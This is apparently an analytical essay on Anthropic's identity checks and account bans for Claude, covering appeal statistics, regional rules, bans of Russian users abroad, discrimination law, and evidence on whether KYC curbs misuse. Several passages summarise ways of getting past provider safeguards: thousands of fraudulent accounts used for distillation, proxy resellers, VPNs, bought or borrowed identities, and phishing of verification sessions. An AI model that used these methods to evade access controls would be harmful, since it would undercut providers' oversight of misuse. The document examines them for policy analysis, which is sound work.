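To appeal, a banned user logs in to the closed account and fills in a form, which goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team. From the same screen they can delete the account or export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an organisation rather than an individual, members can click a button to request a review. In late November Anthropic warned that replies were taking longer than normal.

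Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The table's figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), and those for early 2025 come from Anthropic's August 2025 update. The later figures are quoted from other writers. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, gives the figures for late 2025. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet Xinzhiyuan, gives those for early 2026, which Anthropic released on 23 July.

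| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. About nine in ten appeals failed in the latest figures, and Xinzhiyuan concluded that appealing was close to useless. The failure rate alone doesn't show that, because a careful reviewer would also reject most appeals if most people who appeal broke the rules. Somebody independent would have to check a sample of the rejected appeals to see whether the decisions were right.

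The increase from 3% to 11% is also ambiguous. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or it may have become better at correcting mistakes, perhaps partly by letting flagged users show ID. It reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and the true number of mistakes is probably higher because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. But applying the 11% to all 11.4 million banned accounts would be wrong, since many were probably mass-produced and had no honest owner to complain.

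None of these figures separates bans that followed an ID check from the rest, and they stop in June, before the autumn complaints, for which there are only individual stories. Xinzhiyuan described a developer whose paid Max plan stopped working without warning on 3 October. Anthropic rejected the developer's appeal with a general reference to its usage policy, and replied to a second appeal that the decision was final. Other users reported an appeal screen with no form, only the message "Your account will remain closed".

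### Who may use Claude, and from where

Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy lists the countries and territories where people may use Claude. Russia and China aren't on it. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), by an independent Russian news outlet, summarised who is excluded:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered in one, and their employees, even when those employees are abroad
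- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

Anthropic announced the ownership rule in September 2025 after finding that some groups were getting around its restrictions through subsidiaries in other countries. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, Anthropic was concerned that such companies could use Claude to build services that ultimately helped hostile militaries and intelligence agencies. The rule covers companies more than 50% owned by companies in unsupported regions, "regardless of where they operate", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

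It is less clear how the rule applies to indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, which is below the threshold, but the Chinese company controls the Singapore firm through the holding company. Anthropic said it was worried about control, so it would probably exclude the firm.

None of these rules depends on an individual user's citizenship. A few invented cases show the difference:

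| User | Allowed under the regional rules? |
|---|---|
| US citizen on holiday in Moscow | No, while in Russia |
| Russian citizen in Berlin who works for a German-owned firm | Yes |
| German citizen in Berlin who works for a company registered in Russia | No |
| French citizen using Claude for a Paris firm that is 70% Chinese-owned | No |

A passport wouldn't help Anthropic decide any of these cases correctly, because it doesn't show where the holder is, who employs them or who owns the employer.

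On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy, to take effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Several Russian outlets treated one section, "Clarifying our Supported Regions Policy", as a new restriction. For example, Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic would block organisations under Russian control from the next day, including those that reached Claude through cloud platforms.

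Anthropic wrote that it had updated its Supported Regions page, but Meduza compared the archived version from 12 May with the November one and found that the lists were identical and the page "hasn't changed at all". The "clarifying" section therefore reminded people of the rules without changing them. *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) described it more accurately than Kommersant did, as a clarification of which people and businesses the limits cover.

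Anthropic may have started enforcing these rules more strictly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the company disclosed in October, in the filing US firms must publish before selling shares to the public, that in August and September it had expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts. It estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. So it was willing to lose some paying customers, and the complaints began soon afterwards.

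### The bans of October and November 2026

Users in Russia began reporting closed accounts on 1 October. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), citing the news site The Bell, reported that Anthropic's letters to users cited suspicious signals pointing to a breach of its rules. One user was head of e-commerce at Yandex, the Russian internet company. Another said he had been paying $200 a month for Claude Max for more than a year. Anyone using Claude inside Russia was breaking the location rule, including long-term subscribers.

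Chinese users complained at about the same time, and closed Claude accounts became a major topic on Chinese social media during the national holiday in early October. Other reports described bans on people who had used VPNs, services that make an internet connection appear to come from another country.

In late October, complaints also came from people who said they lived in supported regions. The best-known case is the subscriber in New Zealand, who wrote on Reddit that he was a Russian citizen on a four-year visa, without permanent residency or New Zealand citizenship. When Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian international passport and immediately lost his account, two days after paying for his subscription. "No explanation, no warning, just suspended," he wrote, as Tech Times UK reported.

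Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected similar reports from people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia. One user who lost access after showing a Russian passport could still export his chats, as Anthropic promises on its appeals page, but his appeal failed. Meduza also wrote that the bans affected people who live outside Russia "but lack a residency permit elsewhere". The lack of a permit could help explain the bans, though Meduza gave no count of people with and without permits.

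Holders of Chinese passports had mixed results. Meduza found some who had passed the check. EconoTimes described one Max subscriber who lost access after a review had accepted a Chinese passport, and others who kept using Claude after similar checks. On 11 November users reported a new round of ID requests, which interrupted some people's work in Claude Code. Some who were asked for a second ID said they couldn't change the type of document they had selected, and that the support pages kept leading them back to where they started. EconoTimes didn't name any of these users, so their claims are hard to verify.

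Anthropic does not appear to have answered the complaints publicly. It had not commented when Meduza and Tech Times UK published at the end of October, and by 12 November it had not released totals for ID checks or account closures.

### The estimate that 90% of Russian users were affected

On 30 November, *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026), in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, reported that Anthropic might have restricted access for 90% of its active users in Russia. Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, gave the figure to the state news agency TASS.

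Al-Yusifi (2026), in *До 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с блокировкой аккаунтов*, reported Kopylov's estimate that about nine in ten active accounts of users in Russia had met some restriction, from a request for ID to a complete block. He also estimated that fewer than 5% of the users asked to prove their identity had managed to do so. MWS AI based these figures on information from people in the AI industry, social media posts and a survey of people who pay for AI services.

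Other outlets made stronger claims. CNews wrote in *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) that up to 90% of accounts had lost access. The Belarusian opposition news site Charter'97 published *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a headline that would apply to well over 100 million people, although most of them have presumably never tried Claude.

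CNews's version is less exaggerated than it looks. By Kopylov's two numbers, Anthropic restricts 90 of every 100 active accounts, and fewer than five of those 90 would pass an ID check even if all of them were offered one. At least 85 would be locked out until they passed. "Lost access" is therefore a fair description of most of the accounts, if his numbers are right and users can't get into Claude while a request for ID is pending.

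His numbers are harder to judge, because the published accounts give no sample size and don't explain how MWS AI combined its three sources. People who have lost an account are more likely to post about bans, and probably more likely to answer a survey about them. MWS AI also develops its own language models, so it may benefit if Russian businesses decide they can't depend on Claude. For these reasons, I would say "many" rather than 90%.

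The 5% is ambiguous too. Al-Yusifi reported it as a share of those asked for ID, which would include people who gave up, while Charter'97 reported it as a share of those who submitted documents. It's also unclear whether MWS AI counted people as having passed if their ID was accepted but their account was then closed.

Even if the estimate is accurate, it has little bearing on the case of the man in New Zealand. Kopylov said that it covered only users in Russia and that MWS AI couldn't assess the situation of Russians abroad. Anthropic's rules exclude everyone in Russia, so locking out 90% of users there would mean that enforcement was working. The complaints that raise a question of fairness come from Russians abroad.

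### What could explain the bans

A rule against Russian citizens would explain the overseas cases most simply, since the users lost their accounts right after revealing their nationality. But Anthropic's published policy contains no such rule, and the company did announce its restriction on Chinese-owned firms. The successful Chinese cases also count against a general ban on passports from unsupported countries, though they don't rule out a ban that applies only to Russians.

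Alternatively, Anthropic's systems may treat a Russian passport as a sign that the user is in Russia. Meduza's remark about residency permits fits this explanation well, because a permit suggests that the user lives elsewhere. A ban based on citizenship would also apply to people with permits.

It's also possible that the passport made little difference. The ban letter to the user in Georgia referred to "a large number of signals" that staff had reviewed. If the letter is genuine and similar reviews preceded the other bans, Anthropic must have gathered most of its evidence before users uploaded their passports, since staff could hardly have reviewed it in the moments afterward. Possible signals include VPN use, earlier connections from Russia and signs of account resale. Charter'97 noted that opening an account requires a phone number from a supported country, so people in Russia have had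 to borrow or buy one. Someone who did that before emigrating could still have a suspicious-looking account years later. This explanation fits the mixed results for Chinese passports and Anthropic's expanded enforcement in August and September.

Finally, the pattern may partly reflect who posts. A Russian in Auckland who passes the check has little reason to write about it on Reddit. Some Chinese users did report passing, however, so a careful search for reports from Russians who passed would be worthwhile.

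These explanations lead to different predictions. The table shows what each one implies for a Russian citizen who really lives in New Zealand.

| Explanation | Passport, no suspicious history | Passport and New Zealand residence permit, no suspicious history | New Zealand driving licence, signs of past use in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against Russian citizens | Ban | Ban | No ban, if Anthropic doesn't learn their nationality |
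| Passport treated as a sign of location | Ban | No ban | Probably no ban |
| Other signals | No ban | No ban | Ban |

A journalist could test some of this with a few dozen volunteers who can document where they live and how they have used their accounts. Anthropic could settle it much faster by publishing how many people passed, failed and lost their accounts, broken down by the country that issued the ID and the country they connected from. Users in the European Union can ask the company for the personal data behind a decision, and for an explanation of the logic if the decision was fully automated.

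On current evidence, the most likely explanation is that other signals lead Anthropic to ask for ID, and a Russian passport then tips the decision toward a ban. This is a guess, but it explains the immediate bans, the letter and the Chinese users who passed.

### Why a passport is weak evidence of residence

A passport shows which country regards the holder as a citizen. People keep the same passport when they move, and can usually renew it at a consulate without going home. The Russian international passport doesn't contain a home address. Russians also have an internal passport, which records a registered address, but many don't live there.

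A Russian passport is some evidence that its holder lives in Russia, since most Russian citizens do. But Anthropic is judging a user whose account appears to be in New Zealand, not a random Russian citizen. That user could be a Russian who lives there or a Russian at home using a VPN, and both would have the same passport.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 accounts appear to be in New Zealand. Of these, 100 belong to people in Russia using VPNs, and 200 belong to Russian citizens who live in New Zealand. If Anthropic checked everyone and banned every holder of a Russian passport, it would close 300 accounts, and two thirds of the bans would be mistakes.

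Now suppose it asks for ID only when an account shows other signs of use in Russia, and these signs appear for 80 of the 100 people in Russia but only 10 of the 200 in New Zealand.

| | Check everyone | Check only suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian passport holders in Russia who are banned | 100 | 80 |
| Russian passport holders in New Zealand who are banned | 200 | 10 |
| Share of bans that are mistaken | 67% | 11% |

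Nearly all the improvement comes from the other signals. Checking passports mainly avoids banning people of other nationalities, such as a New Zealander whose account looked odd after a trip to Moscow. Even the better policy wrongly bans ten people, who need an appeal that lets them prove where they live.

A visa, residence permit, lease or recent utility bill would be more useful for that, although each reveals more about the person. Anthropic doesn't mention any of these on its pages about ID checks and appeals. The man in New Zealand might have done better to show a local driving licence, if he had one, because it would have suggested a connection to New Zealand without revealing his citizenship.

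### Discrimination law

Which explanation is correct could matter legally. New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 bans discrimination by businesses offering goods or services to the public, and its definition of national origins includes nationality and citizenship. A rule against Russian citizens would therefore be hard to defend there. A rule about location would be easier to defend because it would apply equally to a New Zealander and a Russian in Moscow. It could still be indirect discrimination if it disadvantages one nationality in practice, but the Act allows that when there is a good reason.

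The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 is similar. It counts nationality as part of race, and a service provider can't justify direct race discrimination by showing that it had a sensible aim. A provider that uses nationality as a stand-in for something else may still break the law. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that British immigration officers at Prague airport had unlawfully discriminated against Roma travellers by questioning them more sceptically than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. This was unlawful even if the generalisation was statistically sound. By the same reasoning, the fact that most people with Russian passports live in Russia may be a poor defence for closing the account of a Russian in London.

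A British claimant would still have to show that nationality significantly influenced the decision, which is hard when the letter mentions only "signals". Anthropic could reply that it acted on connection records or a resold account, and that it would have banned a French user with the same history.

The law varies among supported countries. The European Union's main directive against race discrimination, for instance, doesn't cover differences of treatment based on nationality, though member states can provide broader protection in their own laws. Even a user with a seemingly good legal case may find it slow and expensive to pursue a US company over a $20 subscription.

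## Whether identity checks reduce misuse

The bans Meduza reported among Russians living abroad would be easier to defend if ID checks prevented a lot of harm. The checks could do this by deterring people who fear being traced, stopping banned users from returning, and making it expensive to run many accounts.

### How a check could work

How well an ID check deters misuse depends on what the user has to lose. Someone in Ohio who wants help with phishing emails may think again if Persona has his driver's license, because the police could use it to find him. A hacker who works for his own government doesn't have that worry, and neither does someone who doesn't think he is doing anything wrong.

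An ID check can keep banned users out only if Anthropic or Persona keeps something that identifies them. Deleting that data quickly limits the damage from a leak but makes it easier for banned users to return. Even a permanent record can't prevent a first offence or stop someone from coming back with a friend's passport.

ID checks are the biggest obstacle for people who need many accounts. Someone who wants one account to plan a fraud needs only one ID, and probably has it. A company that wants 5,000 accounts needs thousands of people willing to photograph their IDs, or forgeries good enough to pass. Such forgeries may not be hard to get, since most document checkers did poorly in the US government's tests.

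ID checks don't stop someone who uses another person's account. A thief who steals a verified customer's password, or an API key (a code that lets software use Claude at the customer's expense), is never asked for ID.

The effect also depends on when Anthropic asks for ID. Its spokesperson said in June that it mostly checks flagged accounts. Anthropic could ban those accounts instead, but a check lets it act on weaker evidence. Suppose it has 1,000 accounts that each have a 50% chance of belonging to a reseller. Banning them all would shut out about 500 honest users, so Anthropic might do nothing. If it asks all 1,000 for ID, most of the honest users will pass and some of the resellers won't bother.

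### The fraudulent accounts of February 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

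The total matches Anthropic's figures for each company, which are over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, or about 16.6 million together. All of these counts come from Anthropic.

Suppose verification had added $20 to the cost of each account, almost three times the $7 that a Hacker News commenter quoted for hiring someone to verify.

24,000 accounts × $20 = $480,000

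$480,000 ÷ 16 million exchanges = $0.03 per exchange

Three cents is more than half the price of a 2,000-token answer from Claude Opus 4.6, which cost five cents at Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). But $480,000 is a small sum for a company that trains large AI models.

The calculation leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way:

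- **Resellers share the cost.** The companies got access through commercial proxy services. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.
- **The price may rise.** The first thousand people willing to verify an account for cash are probably easier to find than the next 20,000, especially if Persona notices when the same face turns up twice.
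- **Some traffic avoids the check.** The proxy services also used third-party cloud platforms, which sell access to Claude themselves.
- **Recruiting takes time.** When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A delay of a few weeks might have hurt MiniMax more than the expense.

The companies could also have used fewer accounts more heavily. That would have saved money on verification but made each account more conspicuous. In general:

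added cost per exchange = cost of verifying an account ÷ exchanges per account before a ban

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, has enough detail to repeat the calculation for three later campaigns. The counts are approximate, and the $20 is still an assumption.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
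|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February | 24,000 | 16 million | 667 | 3 cents |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 | 36 cents |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | 267 | 7.5 cents |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | 2,823 | 0.7 cents |

The same check would have cost Moonshot about 50 times as much per exchange as Zhipu, because Zhipu ran far more exchanges through each account. An ID check therefore works best alongside good detection. A $20 check adds 40 cents per exchange if Anthropic bans the account after 50 exchanges, but less than a cent if the account lasts for 3,000.

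### Cases from the September report

The report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the ID checks existed for about half that period. It also lists unauthorised resale of Claude and use from an unsupported country as two signals that can lead to a request for ID.

The largest campaign came after the checks began. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. They had nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and when Anthropic banned these, they quickly switched to a second pool of accounts. Checking everyone at sign-up would have made the second pool more expensive, though perhaps not by enough to deter them. At the peak, they used just over 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800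 per account. A $20 check on each account would have added about two cents per exchange on the first day and less every day after that. Anthropic hasn't said whether it asked any of these accounts for ID.

An ID check would probably have made more difference to a man in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh, who worked alone and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. His own ID would have got him one account. At the $7 price, he could have bought the other 28 for about $200, but that price comes from a Chinese marketplace, and he might not have found 28 willing strangers or wanted to pay them.

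Checks could also have obstructed people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Iranian propaganda institutions got access with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, and an ID check would have forced them to also find a foreigner willing to help them pass it. A group in Russia that built software for attack drones used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A check triggered by location might have caught those eight accounts, which monitoring for weapons work would have missed.

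In other cases, an ID check would have made no difference. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. In both cases, the accounts belonged to real customers who would have passed the check.

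An ID check probably wouldn't have stopped a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. He needed only one subscription, and he had little reason to fear the authorities, since they were his client. His ID would still have helped Anthropic investigate him.

A biology case best shows the value of recognising banned users. In May, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. He was back within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions registered to "fresh identities". A face comparison could have caught him if Anthropic had previously recorded his face and he had shown it again. The scientists who used his platform wouldn't have had to pass a check, because they reached Claude through other companies'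 services.

The report also contains evidence that criminals can defeat identity checks. A Russian-speaking group automated the verification steps on exchanges and marketplaces and stockpiled the resulting accounts. It also set up lookalike verification pages that passed victims' details to the real service. When a victim completed the genuine check, the group took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used these methods against Claude's checks, but the methods wouldn't need much adaptation.

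ID checks look most useful against people who run many accounts on a small budget and people in excluded countries, and least useful against thieves and against capable people who need only one account. Anthropic usually finds misuse in other ways. It used automated safeguards and investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, before it introduced the checks.

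### No published measurement

Anthropic hasn't published any measurement of whether its ID checks reduce misuse. In its September report, it said it bans accounts that fail to verify, but it didn't say how many verification requests or bans there were, or compare misuse before and after the checks began. Its help page explains what the checks are for but gives no results. Forrester expected fewer attacks, and Techzine thought checks could make it harder to use shared accounts to get around export restrictions, but these were predictions.

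Anthropic could test fairly easily whether ID checks reduce misuse. It could ask for ID from a randomly chosen half of its moderately suspicious accounts, keep monitoring the other half as usual, and compare how many in each half broke the rules over the next three months. It would have to look for people who abandoned an account and opened another, because otherwise the check would seem to prevent misuse that had only moved to a new account.

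### South Korea's real-name rule

The best evidence from outside AI comes from South Korea. From 2007, a law required the largest web portals to verify the identity of people who posted comments, and in 2009 it was extended to every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day. The law had bipartisan support after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). Sites had to check each commenter's resident registration number, which is roughly equivalent to a US Social Security number (Infopackets, *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*).

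The policy's name is a little misleading, because people could still post under a nickname once the site knew who they were. That makes it a better comparison for Claude, where the company learns a user's identity but the public doesn't.

The effect on abuse was small. Poynter (2012) reported that South Korea's communications regulator found only a 0.9% decrease in malicious comments. According to other press reports, malicious comments made up 13.9% of all comments in 2007 and 13.0% a year later, so the decrease was 0.9 percentage points, or about 6% of the malicious comments. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that decrease was due to the law. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), an article in the Journal of Korean Law, also judged the system relatively ineffective against online libel.

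Academic studies are somewhat more favourable. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, treated the law as a natural experiment because it changed the rules for everyone on a known date. Poynter quoted researchers who compared comments on two websites from 2005 to 2010. They found significantly less "uninhibited" behaviour overall but no significant change in individual users' behaviour. This could happen if the worst commenters left and everyone else behaved as before. If the same happened on Claude, Anthropic would see less misuse, but some of it would have moved elsewhere.

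Some ordinary commenters apparently left too. *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* (2010) compared message boards before and after the rule. The numbers of posts, comments and participants fell, and people deleted their posts more often. The researchers concluded that the rule had somewhat discouraged people from writing.

The law also gave websites a reason to hold valuable data. In July 2011, when South Korea had roughly 50 million people, hackers stole the names, phone numbers, encrypted registration numbers and other details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and its social network, Cyworld. Korean sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, so the law wasn't the only cause, but it made it harder for them to stop.

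In August 2012 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to strike the rule down. The court found that the rule violated users' right to anonymous expression, websites' press freedom, and people's right to control information about themselves, according to *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement by the Korean civil society group PSPD. *Identity Verification System on Internet*, an entry in CYRILLA's legal database, records that the judges considered the restriction excessive.

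The court counted weak results against South Korea's law requiring real names online, finding "no meaningful decline in the number of illegal postings", according to Tokyo Weekender. The law was also easy to avoid, as The Next Web's *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online* (2012) noted, because abusive commenters could use foreign sites.

The court did later uphold the same identity requirement for message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four, Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

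South Korea's experience applies to Claude only in part. A typed registration number is much easier to fake than a selfie check, so Claude's version should be harder to evade. The Korean law was mainly an attempt at deterrence, and deterring an insult posted in anger is different from deterring a planned fraud. The law also provides little evidence about the cost of running thousands of accounts. Its other effects are more relevant to Claude: some people moved to services without the check, some honest people posted less, and the stored data attracted thieves.

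Later research from China is mixed. Li and Hui analysed more than 1.9 million posts on three forums around the introduction of a real-name rule in June 2017, and found that piracy fell only very briefly and increased in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment platforms that adopted real-name verification at different times, and found that the quality of information improved on the one that adopted it first. The rule may have worked better there because posting stock tips under a traceable name puts the poster's reputation at risk.

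### A test of know-your-customer rules

Financial KYC is older and stricter, but firms don't always apply it. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing who owned them. They emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, these firms are supposed to identify their customers, as banks are. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any at all.

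This study tested whether firms carry out identity checks, not whether the checks reduce crime. Anthropic uses one supplier and one automated process, so it is less likely to forget to ask for ID. The more relevant finding is that a customer who encounters a strict firm can easily find a lax one. Similarly, a person whom Anthropic turns away can try another AI company.

The study is also relevant to Anthropic's business verification, since even a shell company has a name, an address and a registration number. According to the September report, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax.

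### The case for KYC in AI

The best-known early proposal covered cloud computing customers, not chatbot users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposed that US cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. This would close a gap in US export controls, since a foreign firm that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them.

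Egan and Heim's plan is appealing largely because it would affect so few people. Only a handful of organisations can afford the amount of computing power it covers, and most of them are companies, which have less privacy to lose. People with a $20 subscription are far more numerous and have more privacy to lose. Someone who cites Egan and Heim in support of passport checks for Claude users therefore needs a further argument about what an individual can do with a finished model.

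*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Evžen Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to users with verified credentials. A question about how a virus evades the immune system may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to cause harm. An AI system that sees only the question can't reliably tell which, so it will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (Shaun Ee, Chris Covino and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for cybersecurity, that developers should give defenders better access to powerful tools than they give everyone else.

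In September 2026, after studying five cases of worrying biological research, Anthropic similarly concluded that safe access would require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". In two of the cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or poisons, and Claude's filters mostly let them continue.

These are good arguments for checking credentials, but a passport doesn't show that its holder is a virologist with a safe laboratory and an ethics committee. The cases also show the limits of checking institutions, because Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists, and some had state funding. Such a scheme must also check identity, since a university can't vouch for someone anonymous, but most of the work is deciding whom to trust.

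### Open models and borrowed identities

Critics of KYC point out that determined people can borrow or buy an identity, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without showing ID. The September report has several examples of people who were already using other models. The biology platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese researcher who built software for attacking air defences used both Claude and a model running on an internal network, and the finished surveillance platform in Mali relied on local models.

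Proponents can reply that pushing people onto weaker models helps. One researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic judged that these two models gave the researcher only limited help. The same reasoning would apply to an ID check that kept someone off the best models.

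The reply is weaker where a free model is already good enough, as it presumably is for fake news or romance scams. It will also weaken over time if distillation lets other developers catch up. That is a reason to make distillation harder, perhaps with ID checks, though judging by the cost figures, checks alone probably won't be enough.

Users may try to pass an ID check with a borrowed identity. A Hacker News commenter argued that hiring a stranger for this still adds cost and risk. That argument is convincing for small operators, but much less so for a government that can issue its own passports.

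### People who need anonymity

Much of the burden of ID checks falls on honest users, especially those who have a good reason not to be identified. A journalist might use Claude to make sense of leaked documents. A woman planning to leave a violent partner might ask about shelters and court orders, and she has more to fear than most people from a leak of her address. A dissident in exile may have only an expired passport from the government he fled and be afraid to renew it at the consulate.

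The September report shows that dissidents' fears are reasonable. An Iranian organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. A Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Neither had access to Persona's records, but people such agencies are looking for have good reason to avoid creating another record linking their names to their questions.

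Lee reported that South Korea's judges thought real-name rules discouraged dissent because people feared punishment. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, says on its page *Online anonymity* that anonymity also protects users' security, and that attempts to remove it can create new threats.

Evidence about public comments may not apply to conversations with Claude, which are private, but people also become cautious about what they read. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found a sudden drop in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and readers did not have to show ID.

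Most Claude users will probably never see an identity check. A reporter who investigates malware or extremist groups may be more likely to see one, because her questions could look a lot like the ones that Anthropic's systems flag.

They can also say that someone who needs anonymity is free to use another AI service or an open-weight model. This is true, but criminals can do the same, and good alternatives make the check less effective. The option may even favour criminals. A fraud ring can pay a technician to set up a model on its own server, while a woman planning to leave her partner probably has a phone he sometimes looks at and no idea what an open-weight model is.

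## How other AI companies check users, and methods that reveal less

People who leave Claude to avoid an ID check may face one elsewhere. OpenAI, the most obvious alternative, has several such checks, and it was asking some ChatGPT users for government ID before Anthropic announced its own checks.

### The claim that Anthropic was first

In April 2026 The Free Press Journal called Claude's check "a first for major consumer AI chatbots". Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* said only that Anthropic "may become" the first to require such checks.

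The Indian newspaper's version is wrong. Five months earlier, PiunikaWeb (2025) had reported on ChatGPT users whom OpenAI's software had mistaken for minors. They could get the adult version back by uploading a government ID and taking a selfie through Persona, the company Anthropic later chose. One subscriber asked why paying by credit card wasn't enough, and Claude users would ask the same question in April.

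Age checks on ChatGPT go back further. In April 2023 Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to have a system by 30 September to exclude children under 13, as well as older minors who lacked parental consent. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT Age verification issue*, Italian users described choosing between a face scan, an ID card and a credit card on Yoti's site. Several said they completed the check and were then sent back to the start.

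### OpenAI's checks

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through its programming interface. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under the current version, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying more than once may get them blocked. OpenAI may ask for business records as well as, or instead of, a person's ID.

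An organisation that fails OpenAI's verification keeps the access it already had, which makes mistakes less harmful, though still annoying. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer described being rejected on a first attempt with no option to retry. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lists residence permits among the IDs it accepts for this check, which could help Russians who live abroad.

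OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). The software uses signals such as the times of day someone is active, how long the account has existed and the general topics they discuss. If it predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version with extra protections for teenagers. An adult can choose to reverse this with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country.

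OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* gives users more detail about how their data is handled than Anthropic does. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Users may cover the ID number before taking the photo. Persona can evidently work to a published deadline, so using Persona doesn't explain why Anthropic hasn't set one.

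OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* describes a stricter process in Italy, where the check is compulsory and people who miss the deadline can lose access until they verify.

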